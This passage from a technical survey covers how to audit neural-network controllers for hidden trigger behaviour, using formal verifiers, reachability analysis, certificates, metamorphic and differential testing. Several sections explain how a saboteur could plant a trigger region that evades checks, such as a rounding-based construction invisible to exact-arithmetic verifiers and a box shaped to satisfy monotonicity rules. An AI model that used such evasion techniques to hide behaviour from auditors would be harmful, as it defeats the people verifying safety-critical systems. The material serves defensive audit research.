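In the 2026 competition, SoundnessBench had 60 tasks on two networks. α,β-CROWN proved 14 and refuted 45, and its only incorrect answer in the main track was on this benchmark. Vibecheck proved 14 and refuted 39, with no incorrect answers. NeuralSAT proved 14 and refuted 13, but gave eight incorrect answers.

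The competition's count of incorrect answers combines false proofs with invalid counterexamples. The difference matters for an audit because an auditor can check a counterexample by running the policy on it once, while a false proof may go unnoticed. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out.

### Rounding errors

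Verifiers usually model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. The result of a long sum can also depend on the order of the additions, and that order varies between machines.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organizers therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of 0.000001 when checking counterexamples. The allowance raised the number of incorrect answers from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495. It bases its "proofs" on sampling, and its developer describes them as unsound.

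SoundnessBench had 50 tasks that year. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for all 50, while NeuralSAT and CORA reported 30 proofs between them. All 30 proofs counted as wrong with the tolerance and none without it. On a set of 200 image-classification properties, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 properties had both. NNV had the best score on this benchmark without the tolerance, but Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 of its proofs as wrong when the tolerance was applied. One of the methods NNV uses for large networks gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

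The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof, so contradictions can remain unresolved. On 50 tasks about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one task must have both a proof and a counterexample, yet none of the three tools received a penalty.

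For ordinary networks, rounding matters mostly when an output is already very close to the limit. A saboteur could make it matter much more. Let G be the signal from the example controller that is 1 in the box and 0 outside it, and add a few neurons that compute

k = (G + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

command = 0.5 − 1.5(G − k)

In exact arithmetic, k equals G, so the command is always 0.5 and a verifier could correctly prove that the network never brakes. In 32-bit arithmetic, G is too small to change the huge constant, so k is 0 and the network brakes inside the box again. A verifier that allows for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, should not report a proof here. The constant would also look suspicious to anyone who inspected the parameters.

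Machine-checkable proofs address part of this problem. For the two-neuron network above, the verifier would record the split at x = 0 and the inequalities used in each case. For x ≥ 0, these are n₁ = x and n₂ ≥ x − 0.5, which together give y ≤ 0.5. A separate program can check this proof using exact fractions, without repeating the search. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, and a bug or rounding error in the verifier's search can't make the checker accept a false proof.

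Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a long-term goal. The checker must also interpret the network correctly and independently, or it could repeat a mistake like the one about average pooling. A proof in exact arithmetic doesn't cover the rounded calculation that runs in the car, so the saboteur's rounding box would pass the check unless the proof also bounded the rounding error.

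### Verifying the example controller

The box breaks the earlier rule against full braking at gaps above 0.5 and closing speeds below 0.3, so a sound verifier can't prove that rule. No matter how it divides the inputs, some part will contain some of the box, and any correct lower bound on the command for that part must be -1 or lower. With enough time, a complete verifier will return an input in the box or on the innermost part of its ramp, where the command is already below -0.9.

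In the 17-neuron version of the controller, each of the four inputs feeds four ReLUs, which switch on at different values and so divide the input's range into five intervals. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations of intervals. Within each combination, the sum entering the last neuron is a linear function of the inputs, so its largest value lies at a corner and the verifier can calculate it directly. The verifier therefore needs at most 625 such calculations, compared with 6.25 million tests for the grid. If the box were a hundred times narrower in each dimension, the verifier would still need at most 625, while the grid would need 100 million times as many tests.

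A real policy would contain these 17 neurons among many others, and the number of combinations could grow enormously. The ACAS Xu results suggest that a controller with four inputs and a few hundred neurons is still manageable.

All of this depends on someone having written the right rule. Suppose the box is at a gap of about 0.6, and outside it the controller brakes fully only when the car ahead is close.

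| Rule given to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| The command is always between -1 and 1 | Proved |
| Never brake fully when the gap is above 0.9 | Proved |
| Never brake fully | Refuted, probably by an input where braking is correct |
| Never brake fully when the gap is above 0.5 and the closing speed is below 0.3 | Refuted by an input in the box |

Both proofs are correct even though the box is still there. The rule against all full braking covers the box, but a verifier normally stops at its first counterexample, which would probably be a case of legitimate braking because those cases fill far more of the input space. The auditor would have to exclude the legitimate cases and run the verifier again, which amounts to writing the more precise rule.

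For some networks, NNV can compute the complete set of counterexamples instead of just one. An auditor could use this to map every input at which the controller brakes fully, then look for regions separate from the rest. The box would appear as a small region of this kind, even though nobody had described it in advance. But the auditor would still have to choose full braking as the command to map, and the map would not show a box that commanded a strong acceleration.

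## Formal verification of the controller and its plant together

A car can crash even if every command in the final seconds is correct. Suppose the car ahead drives at a constant speed, the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 30 metres per second. The controller brakes fully, which is the best it can do. If braking reduces the closing speed by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 30²/16, or about 56 metres, to bring it to zero, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 16 metres per second. The controller's mistake was not braking earlier, when there was still enough room.

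*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "losing set" for the states from which no action can prevent a failure. For this car, the losing set contains every state in which the gap is below v²/16, where v is the closing speed. A rule about single commands could keep the car out of the losing set, but someone would have to compute the set first, and no algorithm can compute it exactly for sufficiently general systems. The alternative is to analyze whole runs of the policy and the plant together.

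### Following a set of states through time

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a run could reach. It begins with a set X₀ of starting states, usually a box. At each step k, a network verifier bounds the commands that the policy π can give anywhere in the current set. The tool then pushes the set through the plant's equations, f:

Uₖ contains π(x) for every x in Xₖ

Xₖ₊₁ contains f(x, u) for every x in Xₖ and every u in Uₖ

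The tool must also enclose the states between commands, since a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in a tenth of a second. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state before the time limit, no run from X₀ can fail in that time. If a new set lies inside the previous one, runs can never leave that set, and the proof holds for unlimited time.

Each set is an over-approximation, and the error in one set enlarges the next. Suppose x is the difference between a car's speed and its set speed, and the controller corrects half the difference every second. Then u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. With interval arithmetic, the range of u is −0.5 to 0.5, and adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5. The upper bound of 1.5 comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0.5, a command the controller gives only at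 x = −1. After ten steps, the computed range is ±57.7 and the true range is ±0.001.

As with a single network, it helps to keep the command u as a formula in the state x. With u = −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x and the error disappears. For a real network the formula is only approximate, so the tool adds an error term, which can still grow from step to step.

Boxes cause another error, called the wrapping effect. When a pendulum swings, a square of possible angles and speeds rotates. If the tool replaces the square with an upright box that encloses it after every 45 degrees of rotation, and does the same to each new box, every box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the original square is back where it started, but the tool's box is 16 times as wide.

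Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how such errors grow for a simulated rover near a round obstacle. They used two methods to compute the set of states from which a collision was possible. NNV, an existing tool, pushed sets of states through the dynamics and put a box around them at every step. Their own method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, calculated how close the worst-case run from each point on a grid came to the obstacle. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as theirs for runs of half a second and 3.17 times as large for runs of 2.5 seconds. The grid method needs a million points for the rover's three state variables at 100 values each. With the 12 variables of a typical drone model, it would need 10²⁴.

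Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid point with random sensor errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the grid method found, probably because random errors tend to cancel out over a run, while worst-case errors all push the same way.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the failure. This suits an audit because it maps the dangerous states before anyone has chosen a starting set. Working backward is harder with tools that propagate sets, because many states can lead to the same command. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, developed faster ways to propagate sets backward and combined them with forward analysis.

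### The 2026 competition for control loops

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify controllers together with their plants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. For example, the cruise controller had five layers of 20 neurons, and the quadrotor controller had three hidden layers of 64.

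The table gives the range of times for the tools that settled each benchmark. It leaves out immrax, which models a controller that acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved | 0.5–3.2 s |
| TORA (a cart on a spring), three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proved | 0.1–66 s |
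| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | proved | 7–11 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | proved for some climb rates, refuted for others | under 0.4 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved | 0.6–4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | one proved, one refuted | 0.4–825 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted | 1.9–6.8 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved | 3.2–7.2 s |
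| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33–3,466 s |
| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2.3–412 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | open | – |

The tools settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks. For vertical collision avoidance, they used a fixed rule for how hard the pilot accelerates, although the original task allows several choices at each step.

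CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces, and the proof took almost an hour. The way a controller is trained can also make the proof easier. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the navigation controller trained on whole sets of states and 412 seconds to verify the one trained on single points.

Cart-pole is hard partly because the controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof has to bound the network's output 500 times. CORA completed the proof only after the starting range of each variable was cut to 40 percent of its original size, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume. In the docking task, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated runs looked stable, but the sets CORA computed grew too large to be useful.

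Even the full starting sets are often tiny. In the first TORA specification, each of the four state variables starts in a range 0.1 wide and must stay in a range 4 wide, so the starting box fills about 4 ten-millionths of the permitted region ((0.1/4)⁴). Runs from the box also pass through states outside it, but a trigger region that no run enters has no effect on the proof. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the starting ranges of six variables were narrowed a hundredfold, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

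### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that makes it possible to prove something about an unlimited run by checking single steps. One kind, the Lyapunov function, shows that the plant settles at a target state x*. If g(x) is the state one step after x, with the policy in control, a Lyapunov function V must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else

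V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

V(x) = x² works for the speed controller that halves its error every second, because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to check the second condition with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They join the policy, the plant's equations and V into a single function, and the verifier bounds it over a box of states by branch and bound. In one example, the test is

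V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001

so V must fall by about a tenth at every step. The small tolerance is there because both sides approach zero at the target, where no verifier could establish a strict inequality. As a result, the test guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, and the plant could keep moving slightly within that range. A run could also leave the box while V is still falling. The guarantee therefore applies only to starting states with V(x) ≤ c, for some c small enough that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the box.

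A barrier certificate shows that the plant never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- Every state with B(x) ≤ 0 is safe.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The last condition, called forward invariance, means that a run starting in the region where B ≤ 0 never leaves it. For the car at the start of this section, B = v²/16 − d works, where d is the gap in metres. B is zero or less whenever the car has enough room to brake. Under full braking, v²/16 falls exactly as fast as the gap shrinks, so B stays constant.

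To check forward invariance, the verifier searches for a state where B(x) ≤ 0 but B(g(x)) > 0. This can reveal hidden behavior that nobody has described. If the controller accelerated in a small region where the car had barely enough room to brake, a state in that region would be a counterexample. But the example box would pass this check, because extra braking never raises B. A region of wrong acceleration would also pass if the car still had plenty of room to brake afterward.

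Finding a suitable B is usually the hardest part. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses a loop in which a learner trains a network as a candidate for B, and a verifier either proves that the candidate meets the conditions or returns a counterexample for further training. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added a fast gradient-based search for counterexamples between training and verification, because each run of the verifier finds only one. They produced verified certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, but verifying a fairly small network for a task with four state variables could still take more than two hours.

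The cersyve benchmark is based on these tasks. Its proofs cover a whole bounded state space, whereas the TORA proof starts from one tiny box. However, the guarantee applies only where B ≤ 0. Yang and colleagues found that this region tends to shrink during training and in some cases vanished. An empty region passes the verifier's checks because it contains no unsafe states and no run can leave it, but it guarantees nothing. An auditor should therefore check how much of the state space the certified region covers.

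### Proofs that a controller misbehaves

The same mathematics can prove that a bad run exists. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied controllers that swing a pendulum upright or balance a pole on a moving cart. Some were deep networks, and others were small networks or short formulas that imitated the deep ones. An optimizer searched for runs with the largest total penalty, and a second program tried to prove that a repeating motion existed near each one.

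A motion that repeats after m steps satisfies m equations: x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁) and so on, until the last step returns to x₀. If G(X) collects the differences between the two sides, the motion is a solution of G(X) = 0. The program starts from an approximate solution and considers the map

T(X) = X − A·G(X)

where A is an approximate inverse of the matrix of G's slopes. It uses interval arithmetic to show that T maps a small ball around the approximate solution into itself and brings any two points in the ball closer together. The ball must then contain exactly one true solution. Because the program solves for all the steps at once, the wrapping effect does much less damage.

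One pendulum controller from earlier research was the formula

torque = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω)/cos θ + 0.27

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular speed. In the simulator used for training, its average reward was -150, almost the same as the deep network's -149. Cyranka and colleagues then changed only the numerical method that the simulator uses to calculate each step. The formula's average fell to -703, while the deep network's was -138. They proved that under the new method, the formula can keep the pendulum moving in a cycle forever without settling upright.

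Some controllers also failed in the original simulator. One formula scored -9,869.6 over 1,000 steps on its worst run, apparently because it left the pendulum hanging straight down the whole time. The penalty for the angle is θ², which in that position is π², or about 9.87, per step.

The deep networks were more robust but still had problems. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the cart-pole network has a repeating motion, though a mild one in which the pole stays near upright. With a smaller time step, they also found runs in which the network performed extremely badly. They couldn't prove the scores of those runs because interval errors grew too large over many steps through a wide network. They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but they tested only two tasks.

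Researchers have also used formal methods to find failures in controllers for computer networks. whiRL, a 2021 platform by Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, analyzes learned policies that decide how fast to send data, what quality of video to stream, or which computing job to run next. It links several copies of the policy's neural network, one per decision, with rules for how conditions can change between decisions. A neural network verifier then searches for a sequence of decisions that breaks a requirement. whiRL proved that some basic requirements held and found concrete scenarios that violated others. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 network competition included five video-streaming networks, but its tasks concerned properties such as whether a larger input always gives a larger output, not the controller's behavior over a run.

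### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, developers can retrain the controller, but this may introduce new problems elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues instead use the failed proof to decide where to change it. Their tool, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one action in each. It follows these steps:

1. Run reachability analysis forward until some set of states could become unsafe.
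2. Look for a different action there that avoids the danger.
3. If no action works, go back one step and look for an action that allows one more safe step than before.
4. Find one action for each cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, staying close to the original controller.
5. Repeat the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The tool can fix a car that brakes too late because it goes back to earlier points in time. The final patch adds a correction in the chosen cells and leaves the controller unchanged everywhere else.

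On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. The proofs covered about 96 percent of the states within 100 metres where the gap was closing but a collision was still avoidable. Given the losing set in advance, the tool took about 2 seconds and changed 8 percent of the controller's actions, while retraining on counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97 percent. Without the losing set, and with full braking as the only alternative action, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13 percent. In a spacecraft-docking task from ARCH-COMP, it repaired three controllers of its own type. The patch for the one that behaved worst in simulation changed 3,309 of more than 300 million cells.

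A third task, steering a simulated car around an obstacle, shows why a failed proof is hard to interpret. The original controller had no unsafe behavior in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions. Kresse and colleagues note that the possible violations there may be rare failures that the simulations missed or false alarms caused by over-approximation. An auditor looking for hidden behavior would have to examine these regions to tell which. The patch also leaves the other cells unchanged, so any hidden behavior there that doesn't break the rule remains.

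### What the proofs assume

Akinwande and colleagues list what a closed-loop verification problem must specify, including the plant's equations, the possible disturbances, the starting states, and the length and number of time steps. Changing one of these can reverse the result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when it updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. Another tool, immrax, modelled a controller that updates continuously and found a run that violates the specification.

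| Proof | Plant model | Sensor error | Time covered | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, first specification | exact equations for a frictionless cart | none | 20 s | a box 0.1 wide in each variable |
| Certificates of Yang and colleagues | piecewise linear | none | unlimited | the certified region |
| Pendulum motions of Cyranka and colleagues | one simulator with a fixed time step | none | unlimited | the repeating motion itself |
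| Repaired cruise control | car ahead at constant speed | none | unlimited | about 96 percent of the safe states considered |
| Taxiing aircraft of Lin and colleagues | constant speed of 5 m/s | bounded, from test images | 20 s | one state |

Sometimes the plant model is also a neural network. Ladner and colleagues describe a quadrotor stability benchmark in which a small network trained to imitate the aircraft's dynamics replaces the equations. This makes the problem easier to verify, but the proof then applies to the network. Extending it to the real quadrotor would require a bound on the network's error.

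Sensor error matters most when a second network estimates the state from a camera. In the taxiing example, such a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose error limits that covered a given share of them. They could prove the aircraft safe when the limits covered up to 99.68 percent of the errors. With limits that covered 99.7 percent, the worst combination of errors would take it off the runway. The proof would not rule out a crash if a mark on the tarmac caused an error larger than the limits.

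## Checking a policy against general rules and a reference controller

A single command of -1 could be a fault or correct emergency braking. An auditor with no rule for telling them apart can still judge the command by comparing it with the policy's own command for a related input or with another controller's command for the same input.

### Rules about pairs of inputs

Software testers call a rule that links the outputs for related inputs a metamorphic relation. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, give the example of a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that the program gives the same answer for x and x + 2π. In general, if inputs x and y are related in a stated way, their outputs must be related in a stated way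 too. Three such rules make sense for many driving policies:

- Symmetry: if y is the mirror image of x, then steering(y) = −steering(x).
- Monotonicity: if y differs from x only in having a smaller gap, then command(y) ≤ command(x).
- Limited rate of change: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 0.03, then |command(x) − command(y)| ≤ 0.3.

The irrational failures that Li and colleagues found in autopilots break a monotonicity rule for whole drives.

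Symmetry doesn't help with the example controller, because none of its four inputs distinguishes left from right. But the box breaks the monotonicity rule. If the auditor takes an input in the box and reduces the gap by 0.03, leaving the other inputs unchanged, the command rises from -1 to 0.5, so a smaller gap produces more throttle. A box in which the controller wrongly accelerates would also break the rule, because increasing the gap would then reduce the throttle. The box breaks the rate limit too, and none of these rules is specific to hard braking.

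These rules make a hit easier to recognize, but a test still has to land in the box, and each pair takes two evaluations. Emergency braking that takes the policy's output from 0.5 to -1 as the gap shrinks by two metres satisfies the monotonicity rule, so the auditor doesn't have to investigate it. It breaks the rate limit, however, so the auditor would have to exempt it from that rule.

A saboteur could design a trigger region that satisfies monotonicity rules. Suppose the auditor also requires that a higher closing speed never brings more throttle, and the trigger box is at a gap of 0.6 and a closing speed of 0.2. Extending the box to every smaller gap and every higher closing speed would satisfy both rules, but it would make the region about 1,200 times as large, and a random query would hit it about once in 5,200 attempts.

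Passing every test doesn't show that a policy is correct. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a controller that always outputs zero satisfies all three rules above.

### Tolerances and false alarms

Learned policies rarely satisfy such rules exactly. *DeepTest* (2017) tested driving networks by applying changes such as blur to camera images, which should leave the steering angle almost the same. Requiring identical angles can produce many false alarms, while a loose rule can miss real faults. *DeepTest* therefore tied the permitted deviation to the network's ordinary error:

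(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θₜ is the angle for the altered image, θ̂ is the reference angle for the original, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on original images. The tester chooses λ.

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MarMot*, measured false alarms on a small rover that followed a track marked with tape. For every camera image, they also ran the driving network on the mirrored image and computed

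|steering(mirrored image) + steering(original image)|

which is zero if the symmetry rule holds. They smoothed this score over ten images and set the alarm threshold 10 percent above the highest score in seven normal laps. They then tested recordings of 60 drives by deliberately faulty networks, which they had trained with noisy images, wrong steering labels or a badly chosen learning rate. Every drive ended with the rover leaving the track.

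The mirror rule raised an alarm in all 60 recordings. It raised no false alarms in 30 normal laps of one circuit but raised three on the other, a rate that Ayerdi and colleagues give as 10 percent. Four other rules, which require the steering to stay the same when brightness, contrast, noise or blur changes, caught 77 to 83 percent of the faulty drives without false alarms.

The mirror rule did worse with a different network in a driving simulator. It caught 43 percent of 180 episodes in which faulty networks left the road, with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. The contrast rule caught 88 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The networks in both experiments had broad faults, and the rover's faulty networks typically left the track within 20 to 40 seconds. These detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the rules would detect a fault confined to a region that a car crosses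 in an eighth of a second.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested five policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They began with 1,864 simulated runs that had succeeded and changed each one in five ways:

1. They replaced the verb in the instruction with a synonym.
2. They added an object away from the target.
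3. They changed the lighting slightly.
4. They negated the instruction, as in "Don't pick the apple".
5. They moved the target object.

The first three changes should leave the arm's path nearly the same, and negation should change it clearly. If the target moves by a distance D, the path should change by between αD and βD, where the constants α and β are chosen to rule out responding too little or too much. Valle and colleagues compared paths by their Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers as each follows one of the paths from start to finish without turning back.

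They also ran an ordinary check of whether the robot completed the task. The table shows how many of the 9,320 changed runs failed each check, at three tolerances for the difference between paths.

| Tolerance | Failed only the task check | Broke only the metamorphic rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The rules exposed collisions, unsteady motion and roundabout paths in runs that passed the task check. Adding an irrelevant object usually caused the most violations. But Valle and colleagues treat a violation as only a potential fault, and they don't report a false-alarm rate. They also set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of path differences in preliminary results, so the share of runs that broke a rule (77, 48 and 25 percent) partly reflects that choice.

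### Differential testing

In differential testing, an auditor gives two controllers the same inputs and examines where they disagree. This doesn't require any rule about correct behavior, but two different commands can both be acceptable.

Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2025), in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*, compared five versions of openpilot, a driver-assistance system in use on public roads, on three collections of road images. They used statistical analysis to pick out meaningful disagreements, then looked for failures that were severe and persisted over time, and found some. Requiring persistence makes sense because a single wrong command often has little effect on a car. But this requirement would probably discard the example box, which affects only one or two commands before the car leaves it.

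A disagreement also doesn't show which controller is wrong. Yousefizadeh and colleagues address this by combining differential testing with metamorphic rules. Their tool, CoCoMagic, searches for driving scenarios and changes to them, such as an added pedestrian, that make one version of a system break a rule much more severely than another. Comparing the violations then shows which version behaved worse. In simulated tests of InterFuser, one of the autopilots that Li and colleagues examined, CoCoMagic found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than simpler search methods did.

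If no second controller exists, the auditor can train one. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a policy through two hours of tests designed to make it fail. They used the recorded states, actions and rewards to train a second policy, the challenger, without further simulation. They then ran both policies from the same starting states and reported a fault wherever the challenger earned more total reward. The search favored starting states that were new, gave the challenger a large advantage or made the two policies follow different paths.

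In five simulated control tasks, the best training method for the challenger exposed an average of 2,518 faults per task in two hours. Many were near-duplicates. He and colleagues divided the starting states into small regions, and in a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the 3,752 reported faults fell into only 58 of them. Many faults may also have been trivial, because any advantage in reward counted as a fault, however small.

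Challengers that earn more reward don't always expose more faults. In the hill task, the highest-scoring challengers averaged a reward of -126.6 and exposed 2,144 faults, while others averaged -128.2 and exposed 3,752. He et al. argue that if a challenger can't outperform a policy, the policy must already be near-optimal. This seems too strong, because a challenger trained only on a policy's own records may share its blind spots.

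### Proving that two networks agree

Testing compares two controllers only at the inputs someone tries. A verifier can instead try to prove that they agree throughout a region X. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define two networks f₁ and f₂ as ε-equivalent if

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

In the worst case, proving this for ReLU networks is as hard as verifying a single network.

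An obvious approach is to bound each network's output and subtract, but this can fail even for identical networks. If both outputs range from 0 to 1, the calculated difference ranges from -1 to 1, although the true difference is always zero. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a method that bounds the difference directly, layer by layer. Suppose h and h′ are matching values in the two networks, with weights w and w′. Then

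wh − w′h′ = w(h − h′) + (w − w′)h′

If h and h′ are the same number between -1 and 1 and the weights are 2 and 2.1, the formula limits the difference between the two products to 0.1, while bounding each product separately gives a limit of 4.1. A ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge or reverse it, so the verifier can carry the bound on to the next layer.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, combines this idea with zonotopes, geometric shapes that represent how values depend on the inputs. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and copies with some weights removed. VeryDiff proved 150 equivalences and found 153 counterexamples, compared with 121 and 150 for the general verifier α,β-CROWN. In a separate comparison on aircraft networks, VeryDiff proved 169 equivalences, while *NeuroDiff* (2020), a refinement of *ReluDiff*, proved 121.

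The advantage can shrink as the networks' weights diverge. It would probably be small for a policy and a reference trained separately, because similar behavior doesn't imply similar weights. The method also doesn't help prove that two networks always choose the same action from a list, since a tiny difference in scores can change the choice. Teuber and colleagues suggest requiring the same choice only where the reference network's confidence is at least a chosen level δ. This is easier to prove, but an auditor would miss a trigger region where the reference is less confident.

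Until recently, even stating such a property was awkward. Verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB, whose first version assumed one network with one input and one output. Users had to merge two networks into a single file, so the verifier checked a different file from the ones in use. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, present a version that allows several networks in one query. It includes two useful declarations:

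- "equal-to" means that two entries refer to the same network. A monotonicity rule needs this, because it compares the policy's outputs for two inputs.
- "isomorphic-to" means that two networks have the same structure but may have different weights, as after retraining or rounding the weights to save memory.

These declarations let a verifier reuse bounds from one network for the other. The new version also requires each query to specify a number format. Choosing "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding errors, so an auditor worried about a trigger that depends on rounding should specify the format the controller uses. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 verification competition was available in the new language, and that the tools could handle most of them.

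### Comparing the example controller with a reference

Suppose an older speed controller gives 0.5 in and around the box, and stays within 0.3 of the new controller everywhere else. The auditor asks a verifier to prove

|new command − old command| ≤ 0.3

for all inputs between 0 and 1. The commands differ by 1.5 in the box, so the proof fails and a complete verifier will eventually return an input in the box or on its ramp, although the auditor never mentioned hard braking or said where to look.

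Testing the same difference on random inputs takes far longer. The commands differ by more than 0.3 in the box and on most of its ramp, which together fill about 2.1 parts in ten million of the input space. For a 95 percent chance of finding this region, the auditor would need to run about 14 million random inputs through both controllers.

This example assumes that the new controller differs from the old one only by mistake, but some differences are usually intended. Suppose the old controller's command moves steadily from 0.5 to full braking as the gap shrinks from 30 metres to 20, and the new one's does the same from 35 metres to 25. The two commands differ by more than 0.3 at every gap between 22 and 33 metres. The verifier would probably return one of these intended differences first, because they cover far more inputs than the box.

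The largest intended difference is 0.75, so the auditor could raise the tolerance to 0.8 and still find the box. But a box where the new controller commanded -0.2 instead of 0.5 would then pass.

### Choosing a reference

A reference controller can reveal a fault only if it doesn't have the same fault. Ayerdi and colleagues also tried an alarm that went off when the steering commands of ten networks with the same design differed too much from each other. To test it on a faulty type of network, they trained all ten with the same kind of fault. The alarm caught 53 percent of faulty drives on one circuit and 33 percent on the other, while the mirror rule caught them all. The alarm probably missed so many because the ten networks often made the same mistake.

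How likely a reference controller is to share a hidden behavior depends on how the behavior arose. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may behave differently where there is little data, so comparing them can reveal a problem there, but they are more likely to learn the same shortcut. If a saboteur planted the trigger in the training data, both networks may contain the box, in which case a proof that they agree within 0.3 would succeed. If the saboteur wrote the box into the finished policy, a separately trained network would not contain it, but a compressed copy of that policy would. Proving that a compressed copy matches the original therefore shows only that compression added no large differences.

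A simple hand-coded controller is less likely to share a learned fault, but it will disagree more often with a more capable policy. General rules avoid shared training faults altogether, but they have exceptions. Ayerdi and colleagues note that the mirror rule doesn't apply to overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side. A car preparing to overtake may also accelerate as the gap shrinks, which breaks the monotonicity rule.

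## Looking for anomalies inside the network

An auditor who has neither a rule nor a reference controller can look for anything unusual in the policy itself. Outlier detectors record a policy's normal internal values or actions and flag departures from them. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that makes the policy switch to different behavior. Other methods translate all or part of the network into a form a person can read.

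Most methods for looking inside the network still depend on data from runs, and several of the newest detectors don't use the weights at all. The weights that produce the hidden behavior are present even if no test activates them, but an auditor who can inspect them may still need a run that lands in the example box.

### Outliers in activations and weights

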